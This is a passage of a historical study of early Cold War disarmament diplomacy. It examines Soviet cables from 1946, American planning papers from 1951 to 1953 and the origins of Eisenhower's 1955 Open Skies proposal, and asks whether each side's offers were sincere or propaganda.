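By the autumn some people on the Soviet side thought the plan was failing with the public. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Molotov and to Beria to urge a more active policy in place of the Soviet side's "passive defense". He argued that the Soviet position was weak because Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. He had reason to include Beria, whose committee was building the Soviet bomb and seems to have helped write the instructions for the diplomats proposing a ban on atomic weapons.

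On 28 October Stalin said, in written answers to Hugh Baillie, the president of the United Press news agency, that strict international control of atomic energy was necessary. He also said that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and would cut its divisions in western Europe from 60 to 40 (UPI 1946). Holloway presumes that Skobeltsyn's letter prompted the remark about control.

The letter had not yet changed the Soviet proposal. On 27 October Molotov, who was in New York for the General Assembly, sent Stalin four points for a speech (*Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov*, 1946; "Druzhkov" was Stalin's cover name). Molotov wanted the Assembly to call for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on military uses of atomic energy as the first priority. The Security Council would carry this out with the help of all governments. He did not mention control. Within two days, Stalin both approved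 this text and endorsed control to an American journalist.

Stalin's answer to Baillie also committed him to less than an English reader might think, because the Russian word *kontrol'* can mean monitoring as well as control. *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987* (Morriss 1990) notes that Russian has two phrases for arms control, one suggesting keeping an eye on weapons and the other suggesting authority to order or stop their production. Stalin could favour strict monitoring without accepting anything like Baruch's plan for an international owner of mines and reactors.

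### The fifth point

Western critics noticed that Molotov's speech did not provide for international control. A London correspondent in Papers Past's *Molotov's Speech* reported warm agreement with his aim, but added that pre-war experience had shown that disarmament agreements work only if all powers accept the fullest inspection of arms factories. Molotov reported the same criticism to Stalin on 7 November, in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov* (1946). He wrote that the American delegate and press were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they contained nothing about international control.

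Molotov proposed a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with "special inspection bodies" to check both the reduction of armaments and the ban on atomic weapons. He warned that if the Assembly adopted the point, Moscow would have to submit more specific proposals.

This cable gives the propaganda reading its best support among the Soviet papers from 1946. Molotov offered inspection because critics had embarrassed him by pointing out that he had not. He did not argue that inspection would make a ban safer or Washington more likely to agree to one. But his warning about specific proposals suggests that he thought the offer would have consequences, and the Soviet delegation did submit detailed rules in June 1947.

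Stalin agreed on 9 November, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov to Cde. Molotov* (1946). He wanted Molotov to separate inspection of the atomic ban, which "can and should be constant", from inspection of troop and weapons cuts, which should end once the cuts were complete because after that it was "not to our advantage". Holloway's guide reports the difference in duration but omits this reason. Stalin also told Molotov that the cuts must include navies and air forces, and that it would be better to attach the Americans' own proposal on control to the Soviet text, so that Moscow could call the result a Russian-American proposal. *Stalin telegram to Molotov* (1946), a translation of a copy from another archive file, matches the cable on all these points.

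Stalin disliked inspectors who stayed to count the forces that remained, which fits the view that Moscow refused inspection mainly to protect its secrets. He accepted permanent inspection of the atomic ban in a coded message to his own minister, where he had no audience to impress. We do not know how he reconciled this with the bomb programme. He may have thought that the ban would never happen, or that a control body under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, would be easy to manage.

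### Hiding the weak points

Molotov worried about how the time limit on inspection would look. On 25 November, in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov* (1946), he sent Stalin a new version of the fifth point with two commissions, a temporary one for arms reduction and a permanent one for the atomic ban. He advised removing the words that showed the first commission was temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He wrote that Moscow could bring up the time limit later in the Security Council because "we are not tying our hands". Stalin agreed two days later.

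The two men were knowingly deceptive about the terms, but this does not show that they wanted the proposal to fail. Negotiators who hope for agreement also hide unattractive clauses, and if the two men had wanted a refusal, they would have done better to leave this clause visible.

At the end of November the Americans put forward their own draft resolution on disarmament. In *Cable Nos. 512-515, Molotov to Druzhkov* (1946), Molotov recommended accepting it as a basis and listed the changes he would seek. He wanted to add the two control commissions, but "as a last resort" he would not insist on them. The commissions were an amendment to a paragraph of the American draft that already dealt with control, so giving way would not have removed control from the resolution altogether. His willingness to drop them therefore does not necessarily show that inspection mattered to him only as an answer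 to his critics.

Molotov proposed another addition for a reason he did not intend to state in public. A committee of the Assembly had decided that governments should report by 1 January 1947 the troops they kept at home. Molotov's clause would have them report all their forces and armaments, but only when the Security Council took up disarmament, which would cancel the January deadline. Stalin refused in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov to Cde. Molotov* (1946), writing that the clause was "too transparent" and would fail, and that it was not worth giving "the partners" an easy victory. He did not object to the aim of postponing the count of Soviet troops.

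In the same cable, though, Stalin complained that the American draft would delay disarmament by making it wait for treaties that nobody had yet written. He preferred a Security Council resolution but told Molotov not to insist on it. Someone interested only in publicity would hardly have minded a delay. But the cuts he had in mind would have reduced the American and British fleets and air forces, so he could have wanted them for entirely selfish reasons.

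### The veto concession

Moscow also softened its position on the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko. Molotov told the Assembly's political committee on 4 December that the veto would not apply to control and inspection, according to a report in Papers Past. The British delegate, Sir Hartley Shawcross, welcomed this as an important concession.

Three days earlier, Molotov had explained to Stalin why the concession was safe. The Soviet Union could refuse to sign any convention it disliked, and it would not need a veto under one it had signed, because that convention would contain only articles it had accepted. He added in brackets, "if such a convention becomes a fact at all". His public concession therefore matched his private position, though he doubted that there would be a convention.

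Moscow also kept its veto over the rules for inspection. Molotov said in public that the great powers had to adopt the control commissions' regulations unanimously. On 8 December, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported to its government that his deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, seemed to have orders to concede nothing and kept repeating that the Security Council would write those rules. Moscow could therefore have blocked any inspection it disliked at the drafting stage. In another cable, the Australians complained that friendly governments were increasingly willing to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises".

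The committee unanimously adopted a resolution on 14 December, with most of the wording Molotov had proposed. The Spectator's *Arms and Peacemaking* described "sudden and unexplained reversals of Russian tactics" at the time. The cables explain much of this. Molotov had reported that silence on control was hurting the Soviet case, and Stalin had decided it was better to adopt American language than to be seen opposing it.

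Holloway doubts that either leader expected or wanted an agreement, and thinks Stalin also wished to keep Washington from benefiting politically from its monopoly. That gave Stalin reason to attack the Baruch Plan while presenting an alternative "as coherent as possible". This seems right, though Holloway infers the aim from Stalin's situation. Stalin and Molotov did not discuss in any of these cables what they would do if Washington accepted a ban. Historians have found no such discussion in the American papers on the Baruch Plan either.

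### Control rules and quotas, 1947–1948

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union made the specific proposals that Molotov had foreseen. Under these, governments would keep their own mines and atomic plants, and an international commission would inspect them periodically and investigate suspected violations. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser at the talks, compared the scheme with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their civilian plants. He thought that a treaty of this kind in 1948, when only one country had nuclear weapons, and few of them, could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it.

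Western delegations replied that occasional visits to plants under national control would not catch a government that diverted material or built a secret plant. Their worry looks better founded now than it could have then, because Stalin was building secret plants. Goldschmidt's hope depends on Stalin stopping the programme, but Gromyko believed he would not have.

Moscow then used the American rejection in its propaganda. In a speech to the General Assembly later in 1947, printed under the heading *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Soviet delegate said that his government had submitted rules for international control and that the United States above all had opposed them because it believed its monopoly would last. The Soviet Union had thus answered the criticism of 1946 and gained a grievance of its own, whether or not it had hoped for a refusal.

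In November 1948 Soviet officials prepared a response to another idea, quotas limiting each country's uranium mining and atomic production. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), marked "approved" by hand, contains the instructions for the Soviet delegation. The delegates were not to refuse to discuss quotas. They were to treat any talks as exploratory, find out what other governments wanted, and argue that quotas did not address the main question, the prohibition of atomic weapons.

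These are instructions to talk without intending to agree, at least on quotas. The paper also gives a substantive reason for opposing quotas, which is that they would lead to demands for an international control body that would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR". Someone added by hand that this would happen while there was no ban and the Anglo-Americans had many bombs. Soviet diplomats had been saying this in public since 1946, but here officials wrote it to one another in a secret paper, so the fear of hostile inspectors was not just an argument for public debate.

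Someone on the Soviet side had evidently suggested supporting quotas as a "means of fighting" the American plan for international ownership of mines and plants. The drafters rejected this too, arguing that the demand for international ownership would continue even if quotas were adopted.

### The Stockholm appeal of 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, before the next large Soviet-backed campaign began. In March 1950 an international committee of peace campaigners, led by the French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, met in Stockholm and issued an appeal. They demanded a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control, and declared that the first government to use the bomb would be guilty of a crime against humanity. The organisers claimed about 500 million signatures, including those of almost every adult in the Soviet Union.

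The Soviet party had set the purpose of such campaigns before the Stockholm meeting. In November 1949 the Cominform, through which Moscow coordinated European communist parties, told its members to make the struggle for peace the centre of all their work. The Stockholm appeal suited Soviet interests because it condemned atomic weapons, in which the Americans had a long lead, and left out armies, in which the Soviet Union was stronger. In the spring of 1950, while activists were collecting signatures, Stalin approved Kim Il Sung's plan to invade South Korea.

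The appeal is therefore much easier to classify as propaganda than anything Gromyko or Molotov proposed in 1946, but it is a poorer test of the gamesmanship thesis. The organisers made no offer to Washington and set out no terms of inspection, so governments had nothing to accept or reject. They addressed Western voters directly and did not need an American refusal to reach them. The millions who signed may well have wanted exactly what the text demanded.

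### Khrushchev and the abolition of armies

Nikita Khrushchev returned to making offers to governments, and on 18 September 1959 he proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years and keep only police. States would first reduce their armies, then disband them and close foreign bases, and finally destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles. Inspectors would gain access in step with disarmament, so they would have full access only once it was complete.

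Morriss traces general disarmament in official Soviet policy to 1922, when the government praised its delegates for proposing it at the Genoa conference. Lenin had earlier called every peace programme a deception unless its main object was to explain the need for revolution. Khrushchev therefore took up a proposal that his predecessors had seen largely as a way to address foreign workers directly, bypassing their governments.

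Khrushchev's 1959 plan was safe to propose because it was so sweeping that the West was unlikely to accept it. Moscow had used its army to crush the Hungarian rising three years before, so suppose it valued losing that army at −100 and a Western refusal at +3. By the formula in the earlier worked example, a bluffer would then gain by proposing as long as the chance of acceptance was below 3/103, or about 3%. Khrushchev could be at least 97% confident that the West would not abolish its armies in four years. However, he also listed smaller steps for governments not ready for the whole plan, including a nuclear-free zone in central Europe and a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. These were easier to accept, and a leader interested only in refusal did not need to offer them.

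In the recollections he taped in retirement, Khrushchev gave a reason for keeping Western inspectors out. If they had travelled around the country, he said, they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and this might have tempted the West to attack. In 1959 he boasted of mass-produced rockets when he had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. He dictated the tapes without access to his files and with a reputation to defend, so they are weak evidence about his plans for disarmament. His admission of weakness is more credible because he had spent years in office claiming the opposite.

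Khrushchev's cuts in the Soviet army are harder to dismiss as propaganda. By his own figures, the armed forces fell from about 5.8 million men in 1955 to 3.6 million at the start of 1960, and he then announced a further cut of 1.2 million. No treaty required these cuts. In a December 1959 memorandum to the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, he proposed cutting a million men or more whether or not the West did the same. He argued that missiles had made such a large army pointless, and he also hoped the cut would strengthen the effect of his disarmament proposals abroad.

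Khrushchev believed in the troop cuts and also expected good publicity from them. Many thousands of officers lost their careers, and senior commanders objected. He would not have accepted this if he had not meant the cuts, but they show only that he wanted a smaller army. He had reasons to want one regardless of what the West did, because the economy needed workers and the small generation born during the war was about to reach conscription age. He could also save the money without admitting inspectors, which reduced his need for a treaty. When the Berlin crisis grew worse in July 1961, he suspended the last cut with about half of it complete.

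### What historians still cannot see

The Soviet record is far thinner than the American one. Holloway's guide to Stalin's files lists eleven documents, ten of them from October to December 1946. None dates from June 1946, when Moscow was deciding to put a ban on atomic weapons before international control. In the Soviet cables a minister asks for approval and Stalin grants or refuses it, usually in a few lines. For the Baruch Plan alone, historians have the consultants' report, the advice of the Joint Chiefs, private letters from Truman and the diary of a man who helped design the plan, and these show American officials disagreeing with one another.

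More Soviet records have become available since Morriss warned in 1990 that the "sometimes obsessive secrecy" of Soviet decision-making made his conclusions tentative. In *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, Parrish and Narinsky (1994) used newly opened Foreign Ministry and Communist Party files, but still called the evidence on Stalin's policy incomplete. Russian editors have since published many volumes on the atomic project, as well as an official's brief notes of Khrushchev's Presidium meetings, which often contain only a phrase or two for each speaker.

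Much of the remaining Soviet record is still unavailable. The Russian presidential archive, which holds many of the leadership's most sensitive papers, opens its files selectively, and most Cold War records of the General Staff and the foreign intelligence service remain closed. Researchers would look in these archives for a Soviet estimate of what foreign inspectors might find, or for a general's warning that Washington might accept a Soviet offer.

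Some of the evidence may never have been written down. In his cable of 27 October 1946, Molotov told Stalin that he would speak about the veto, the atomic bomb and arms reduction "as we spoke about during my stay in Chernaya Rechka". No notes of that conversation have come to light.

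## What did Washington want from the disarmament proposals of 1951 to 1953?

Stalin and Molotov discussed in their cables how each clause of an offer would look to the public. American officials did the same in 1951 and 1952, at greater length. In July 1951, four months before the next large Western offer, they also wrote down how they valued Soviet acceptance and Soviet refusal. Historians have nothing so explicit for the Baruch Plan.

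### The census of arms and Vyshinsky's laughter

On 7 November 1951 the United States, Britain and France announced a disarmament plan, which Truman explained in a broadcast that evening (Truman Library, 1951). It would begin with every country that had substantial forces keeping a running inventory of its troops and weapons, which UN inspectors from other countries would check. The inventory would start with the least sensitive information, and inspectors would finish each stage before beginning the next. Governments would meanwhile negotiate the cuts. Atomic bombs would enter the inventory "at the appropriate stage", and a ban on them would eventually follow under the plan that the UN majority had approved after Baruch's plan.

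Truman prepared his listeners for a refusal. He said that a country unwilling to accept the inventory "is not really interested in disarmament". He also conceded that real progress might be impossible while the fighting in Korea went on. As in 1946, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory before the United States gave up any weapons.

Andrei Vyshinsky, by then Soviet foreign minister, replied in Paris the next day. According to the UN General Assembly's *336th Plenary Meeting* (1951), he argued that the three governments meant to go on arming and had added words about peace only because the public demanded them. He challenged Acheson, now Secretary of State, to say whether he wanted a ban on atomic weapons with control, or control without a ban. The question was fair, because Truman had put inspection first and given no date for the ban. But Vyshinsky spoiled it by telling the delegates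 that he had hardly slept because he "kept laughing". Time reported that only a few people in the galleries laughed with him.

About two weeks later Vyshinsky returned with counter-proposals, which Acheson summarised in the State Department's *First Progress Report on NSC 112* (1952). Vyshinsky wanted an immediate ban on atomic weapons, a one-third cut in the great powers' forces within a year, and a world disarmament conference. Moscow would consider a control system only after the ban. Iraq, Pakistan and Syria persuaded the Assembly to send the four powers into private talks, which brought their positions no closer.

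In a 1951 telegram (*Telegram, A. Gromyko to Cde. I.V. Stalin*), Deputy Foreign Minister Gromyko asked Stalin how Vyshinsky should vote. The reply, in a Wilson Center translation, was that Vyshinsky should support India if it proposed sending both sides' drafts to a commission, and otherwise vote against the Western draft. On 19 December the Assembly's political committee adopted the Western resolution by 44 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, including India, Indonesia and Egypt. Acheson noted that the sponsors had accepted minor amendments to win as many votes as possible.

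### What the two departments expected to gain

The policy paper behind the offer was NSC 112. The Secretaries of State and Defense sent it to the National Security Council, the President's committee on foreign and military policy, and the government adopted it on 19 July 1951. NSC 112 concluded that proposing a phased, verified inventory as the first step of a disarmament programme "would be advantageous to the United States if accepted by the USSR" and would also help "for its propaganda value even if rejected".

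This conclusion plainly describes a proposal that would benefit Washington whether Moscow accepted or refused it. It is better evidence than Baruch's wish for a vote at the end of 1946, because officials wrote it before they made the offer and the government then adopted it. Acheson also acted on it, telling the Council in January 1952 that his department would keep the new Disarmament Commission focused on disclosure and verification, "principally" for the reasons in that conclusion.

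But the two secretaries did not say which answer they preferred. The word "even" suggests that they thought acceptance the better result, though a single word is weak evidence. The terms of the plan are better evidence. If Moscow had accepted the first stage, inspectors would have entered a closed country whose forces Western intelligence struggled to count, and Washington would have made no cuts in return. Washington had so little to lose from acceptance that it did not need to arrange a refusal, and it also had little reason to ask whether the terms would attract Moscow.

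The plan did not come from publicity planners alone. John Hickerson, who ran the State Department's UN affairs, wrote to Acheson in the memorandum *Regulation of Armed Forces and Armaments* that State and Defense had worked on it for several months. The British had "simultaneously and independently" developed a similar programme, and officials from the two countries then drafted a joint outline. Both governments probably believed in the plan, since they arrived at much the same one separately, although a shared opponent and similar worries among their voters could also help explain the similarity.

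### The Psychological Strategy Board's score sheet

Truman created the Psychological Strategy Board in 1951 to coordinate American efforts to influence foreign opinion. After the vote, the Board's *Effectiveness of the US-UK-French Disarmament Proposal in the United Nations* (25 January 1952) assessed how the offer had been received. It was a preliminary study for the Board's information, written by staff whose job was to measure opinion, so its emphasis on publicity is unsurprising. The staff discussed six opportunities and five dangers.

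| Opportunity or danger | The staff's judgement |
|---|---|
| *Opportunity:* lay the groundwork for disarmament on terms acceptable to American strategy | Significant progress, through the new Disarmament Commission |
| *Opportunity:* persuade Moscow of peaceful American intentions | No sign of success so far |
| *Opportunity:* convince allies that Washington was trying | Qualified but substantial success |
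| *Opportunity:* convince countries less involved in the Cold War | Some progress, especially in India |
| *Opportunity:* end the Soviet near-monopoly on "peace" propaganda | A useful beginning |
| *Opportunity:* prepare the way for inspection, and meanwhile draw attention to the iron curtain | Access most unlikely for now, but the issue worth pursuing |
| *Danger:* look insincere | Only partly avoided |
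| *Danger:* give Moscow an opening for atomic propaganda | Unavoidable |
| *Danger:* snub countries outside the quarrel | Largely avoided for the time being |
| *Danger:* seem to issue an ultimatum | Avoided almost completely |
| *Danger:* let Soviet counter-offers divide the West and slow its rearmament | No clear Soviet success yet, but still possible |

Most European newspapers believed that the American offer was sincere. A vocal minority did not, and in India doubters were in the majority. Some critics thought that nobody could seriously propose disarmament at such a tense moment. Others pointed to the harsh language of American spokesmen and to Acheson's mid-debate departure for a NATO meeting in Rome.

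Many European papers were relieved to see the West put the Soviets "in the position of having to say 'no'", which the staff counted as a gain. The staff called Vyshinsky's laughter "a major blunder", though they thought his later counter-proposals had repaired some of the damage. The complexity of the Western plan was a problem, and the staff cited a London editorial that found the plan far less dramatic than the Soviet demand for a ban.

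Supporters of the gamesmanship thesis could put much weight on the staff's conclusion that the Soviet refusal of genuine inspection "can be exploited psychologically". The staff wanted to do this to gain acceptance for inspection and to show that Moscow had to relax the iron curtain. On paper, then, they wanted to use the refusal to press for eventual acceptance. But they also thought that inspectors were most unlikely to get into the Soviet Union in the atmosphere of the time, so in the short run the pressure could produce little except publicity.

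The staff then suggested exploring an agreement on limited inspection, with no prior commitment by either side to disarm. People who wanted a refusal would hardly look for a smaller demand that Moscow might accept, and Vyshinsky had just made what looked like a concession on the "continuous" inspection of atomic plants. But Moscow had already rejected a similar French idea in 1949. The staff also thought another refusal would be useful because it would help people understand that the iron curtain was the main cause of distrust. The CIA's *Memorandum for General Smith from FNJ* (1952), which summarized the study for the agency's head, General Walter Bedell Smith, included the sentence about exploiting the refusal but left out the idea of limited inspection.

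The staff advised Washington to be patient and moderate so that it would not look insincere, and to repeat the offer until everyone could see that it was settled policy. Even a government that took this advice only for its image would have to leave the offer open for years, during which Moscow might accept it.

### Would Washington have honoured a Soviet acceptance?

The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) summarise a secret meeting on 6 May 1952 between officials and five outside advisers. Paul Nitze, the head of the department's policy planning staff, said there that Washington had made a serious proposal. It had deliberately avoided making the proposal primarily a propaganda manoeuvre, he said, because the government would have to "live with" it for a long time. Nitze had a motive to say this, since he was defending his own department's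 work. But he was speaking in secret, and his practical reason would hold even for a cynical government.

Other remarks at the meeting suggest limits to what Washington would have carried out. Nitze said that no inspection could begin without an armistice in Korea, a condition Truman had publicly hinted at. Hickerson believed that disarmament could come only after the great powers settled their main political disputes. He explained that Washington had decided not to make this a condition because the peoples of the free world would not take its proposals seriously if it did. He may have meant that the government had dropped the condition, or only that it had stopped mentioning it. In the second case, officials could have raised it again if the Soviets had accepted.

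Nitze also said that the department worried that Moscow might "actually do something concrete to reduce tensions", because the free world might then neglect its rearmament. The Psychological Strategy Board's staff had similarly warned in January that if the public came to expect disarmament soon, Washington would have made a psychological commitment that it could not fulfil "without jeopardizing our security".

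These two remarks are the closest that American papers of the period come to warning that Moscow might accept the disarmament proposals. Neither quite does so, because Nitze was discussing an armistice in Korea and the staff were discussing Western public opinion. But the remarks show that large cuts would have been unwelcome in 1952, when NATO was in the middle of its build-up and Nitze did not expect the West to have an adequate deterrent until after 1954.

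The staged plan protected Washington from this problem. If Moscow had accepted in 1952, inspectors would first have counted troops, and NATO would have kept its armies for the time being. Washington would probably have carried out that stage once the fighting in Korea stopped, because it stood to learn a great deal. It is much less certain that it would have gone on to the cuts. In terms of the earlier payoff example, Washington was a proposer that gained either way, but the records do not show whether it preferred acceptance or refusal.

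Benjamin Cohen, the American deputy on the Disarmament Commission, told the meeting that the British were "most anxious" to offer something Moscow might be readier to accept. They thought the American formula, which based the size of each army on population, would leave the West much stronger than the Soviet bloc. Three weeks later the three governments proposed the same range of ceilings for China, the Soviet Union and the United States. This was a move towards fairer terms, which a proposer hoping for refusal would have had no reason to make.

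Two of the advisers suggested offers that would have tested both sides more directly. Allen Dulles, the deputy head of the CIA, proposed that each country open just one factory or military installation to a neutral UN commission. Vannevar Bush, who wrote the 1945 scheme for atomic control, suggested that the two governments promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, a promise Washington could check without sending inspectors. John Ferguson, Nitze's deputy, doubted the value of Bush's idea. He said that if Washington proposed a measure without inspection, it would lose "the flavor and core of the U.S. argument" that verification must come first.

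Ferguson's objection can support either side. He may have cared more about winning the argument than about stopping hydrogen bombs. Or he may have sincerely believed in verification and feared that one unverified agreement would make it harder to demand inspection in the next. Bush had mentioned another advantage of Soviet refusals, saying that the Communist rejection of the atomic proposals had strengthened American public support for the atomic programme and made large appropriations possible. The meeting agreed that both men's ideas deserved careful study, but neither was among the five papers that the United States put before the commission in 1952. On 1 November the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, although the advisers had urged it to postpone the test.

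### The Oppenheimer panel and the decision to keep talking

The five advisers chose Oppenheimer as chairman, and the group became known as the Oppenheimer panel. In June an expert witness urged them to consider disarmament separately from whether the Soviets would accept a plan, according to the minutes (CIA, 1952). By September they were unsure whether to write a report at all. Allen Dulles told Acheson that the panel feared a leak (record of conversation, Truman Library, 1952).

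State Department officials were also nervous, because they thought the UN talks were going well. *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*, an official State Department collection, includes a memorandum of 5 September to Acheson from Durward Sandifer, one of Hickerson's deputies. In it the department claimed "a successful initiative" and an "unusually favorable position vis-a-vis the USSR". Sandifer recommended the most careful examination before anyone took a step that might affect this initiative. The Disarmament Commission had been meeting for seven months without agreeing on anything of substance, so the favourable position can only have been in the contest for public opinion.

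Two months later Howard Meyers, an official in the same part of the department, was franker. In *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission*, a briefing for the incoming Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, he wrote that disarmament activities "return little but propaganda benefits", but that these were large enough to justify going on. He wanted to show that the door was open to Moscow and to satisfy the strong popular desire for disarmament in the West. He still wanted an agreement with Moscow "if possible", but he advised against working out the details of any plan until the Soviets affirmed that they were willing to negotiate, which he said they had not done. This would have saved effort if Moscow was not serious, but it would have given an undecided Moscow only a vague outline to consider.

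The panel submitted its report, *Armaments and American Policy*, in January 1953. Its members saw little promise in the UN disarmament talks and recommended that the United States disengage from them. They also called for greater candour with the American public about the atomic danger, closer consultation with allies, stronger air defences for North America and better communication with Moscow. Oppenheimer (1953) made some of this argument public that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He wrote that the attempt to control the atom through friendly co-operation had failed, and that Washington needed less friendly proposals for dealing with a secretive and hostile government.

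Meyers and the panel both saw that the UN talks were producing no agreement. Meyers thought the publicity was worth having, but the panel wanted to look for an understanding with Moscow elsewhere, which suggests that its members did not regard the talks as a serious channel for one. The panel did not accuse officials of hoping for refusal. Following its advice would have meant giving up the propaganda benefits that Sandifer and Meyers valued and closing the one forum where Moscow could publicly accept Western terms.

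Eisenhower's National Security Council took the report seriously enough to form a committee with the same title. According to the State Department collection, the committee met in March 1953. But the United States did not leave the talks. It joined the private Subcommittee in April 1954, and Moscow accepted the Western troop ceilings there a year later.

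## Was Eisenhower's Open Skies offer of 1955 propaganda?

At Geneva on 21 July 1955, ten weeks after Moscow accepted the Western troop ceilings, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet leaders that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their whole territory. Newspapers soon called the plan Open Skies. Several Americans wrote down what Eisenhower and his advisers said about it in private on the day before the speech and in the week after it. Their notes show more clearly how a president valued Soviet acceptance and refusal than anything that survives from 1946.

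### What Eisenhower offered

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then provide facilities for the other to fly over its country, take as many photographs as it liked and carry them home to study. He wanted to begin "immediately". He addressed the offer only to the Soviet delegates, which left out the territory of allies.

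Eisenhower argued that no known method could find every hidden bomb, which Soviet negotiators also conceded. He said many earlier disarmament proposals had therefore promised more than inspectors could check, but photographs could at least make a large surprise attack harder to prepare in secret. The United States would reduce its armaments once a system of inspection "is proved", he said, but he gave no figures or date.

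Eisenhower also told the conference that he had been looking for something to say that would convince everyone of America's "great sincerity" about disarmament. This remark is consistent with a propaganda motive, but also with an honest wish to answer the Soviet Union, which had accused the United States of insincerity for nine years.

### From Quantico to the villa in Geneva

At least three men or groups have a claim to the idea of Open Skies. In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, the special assistant who advised Eisenhower on the psychological side of foreign policy, assembled a group of experts at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* lists a letter to Rockefeller from the group's chairman, the economist Walt Rostow, and names the group as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, meaning the vulnerabilities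 of the Soviet bloc. In *Open Skies* (1982), Rostow traced Eisenhower's proposal to this meeting. He knew the episode firsthand, but he also had an interest in the panel's reputation.

Some officials thought the panel was too soft to be useful in a propaganda war. In a staff memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, the army officer Corso (1955) called the panel's proposals unrealistic. He objected to its view that Soviet leaders were acting from fear of Western strength and that trust was essential to any effective control of armaments. He wrote that Communists could not be trusted. Corso was hostile to the panel and may have exaggerated, but the panel he describes believed in bargaining with Moscow, at least on some subjects.

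Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, gave a different account of the idea's origin. In *Mr. Harold Stassen* (1977), an Eisenhower Library interview, he said that the plan came "directly out of our studies" and that others claimed credit only after it had made such an impression. His own group of scientists, officers and economists had also held a session at Quantico, which probably added to the confusion over credit. The president's son John said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John Eisenhower* (1986) that his father had heard such ideas in Washington, set them aside, and at Geneva "sincerely believed that he thought it up for the first time".

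The origin of the Open Skies plan is evidence of its motive. If it came from Rockefeller's office, it probably began as a way to influence opinion, and if it came from Stassen's, as part of a policy on inspection. But both offices were apparently working on it that spring, so its origin does not settle whether it was propaganda.

John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, distrusted Rockefeller's part in the preparations. *Memorandum of a Conversation* (Dulles, 1955) records that on 12 July Rockefeller gave him a booklet meant for the president, titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles replied that he was supposed to be the president's principal adviser on foreign affairs and would not stay in office on any other terms. By Stassen's account, Dulles also wanted to keep disarmament out of the summit, and to keep Stassen and Rockefeller out of the delegation because their presence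 would suggest a readiness to discuss it. Eisenhower sent the two men to wait in Paris.

Dulles did not object to the idea itself. On 16 July, two days before the summit opened, he reported to Eisenhower on a meeting with the NATO countries. *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (Goodpaster, 1955) records that he mentioned "photographic inspection" seemed to have a great deal of promise.

On the morning of 20 July Eisenhower and Dulles had breakfast with the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and his foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955) shows that they were thinking about public opinion. Macmillan warned that the Russians would make headway in the world with their simple "Ban the Bomb" slogan, and the four men agreed to answer it by pointing out how inadequate the Soviet inspection plan was.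 They then discussed a trial of inspection in Europe that would exclude Soviet, British and American territory.

Eisenhower said he would go further. He was ready to include every American installation and to agree to mutual flights over the United States and the Soviet Union, and "he did not feel there would be anything lost to us". When Dulles worried about Soviet aircraft watching war games, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let them watch. He thought the Russians already knew most of the facts because the United States had no iron curtain. The American government's published report on the atomic bomb contained a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, "a perfect bomber's map".

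Eisenhower said this in private, the day before the speech, and he was talking about what would happen if Moscow agreed. No comparable remark by Baruch or Truman is known. Eisenhower may have been trying to impress the British, but he did not need to go beyond the European trial they were discussing.

Rockefeller and Stassen had arrived from Paris that morning. At 6 p.m. they joined Eisenhower, Dulles, Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Alfred Gruenther, the NATO commander. Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official, came in as the meeting began, and the State Department's *July 20, 1955* quotes his account. Nobody argued against the plan or against announcing it the next day, but they disagreed about whether Eisenhower should include it in a longer statement on disarmament or present it alone.

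Stassen remembered the same argument. He said that Dulles wanted to save the plan for a reply to the Russians, and that he had warned that Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, would be chairing and would close the session before Eisenhower could speak a second time. Bulganin opened the next day's session with a statement. Eisenhower then told Dulles that Stassen was right and read out the whole plan.

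The men who argued over the best moment to announce the offer were certainly thinking about the audience. But Radford and Gruenther would have had to accept Soviet aircraft photographing their bases, and neither objected. They may have kept quiet because they were sure Moscow would refuse, or because they agreed with Eisenhower that the deal favoured the United States.

### "Take me up on my proposal"

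Bulganin said his government would study the proposal. At a buffet afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, gave Eisenhower a different answer. Two American records of what he said differ slightly.

*Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955) is probably the more accurate account, since Charles Bohlen, the ambassador to Moscow, was present and the State Department filed his note under the next day's date. Bohlen called Khrushchev's reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had, and that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, which the plan would leave as they were. He nevertheless "expressed his conviction that the President was sincere".

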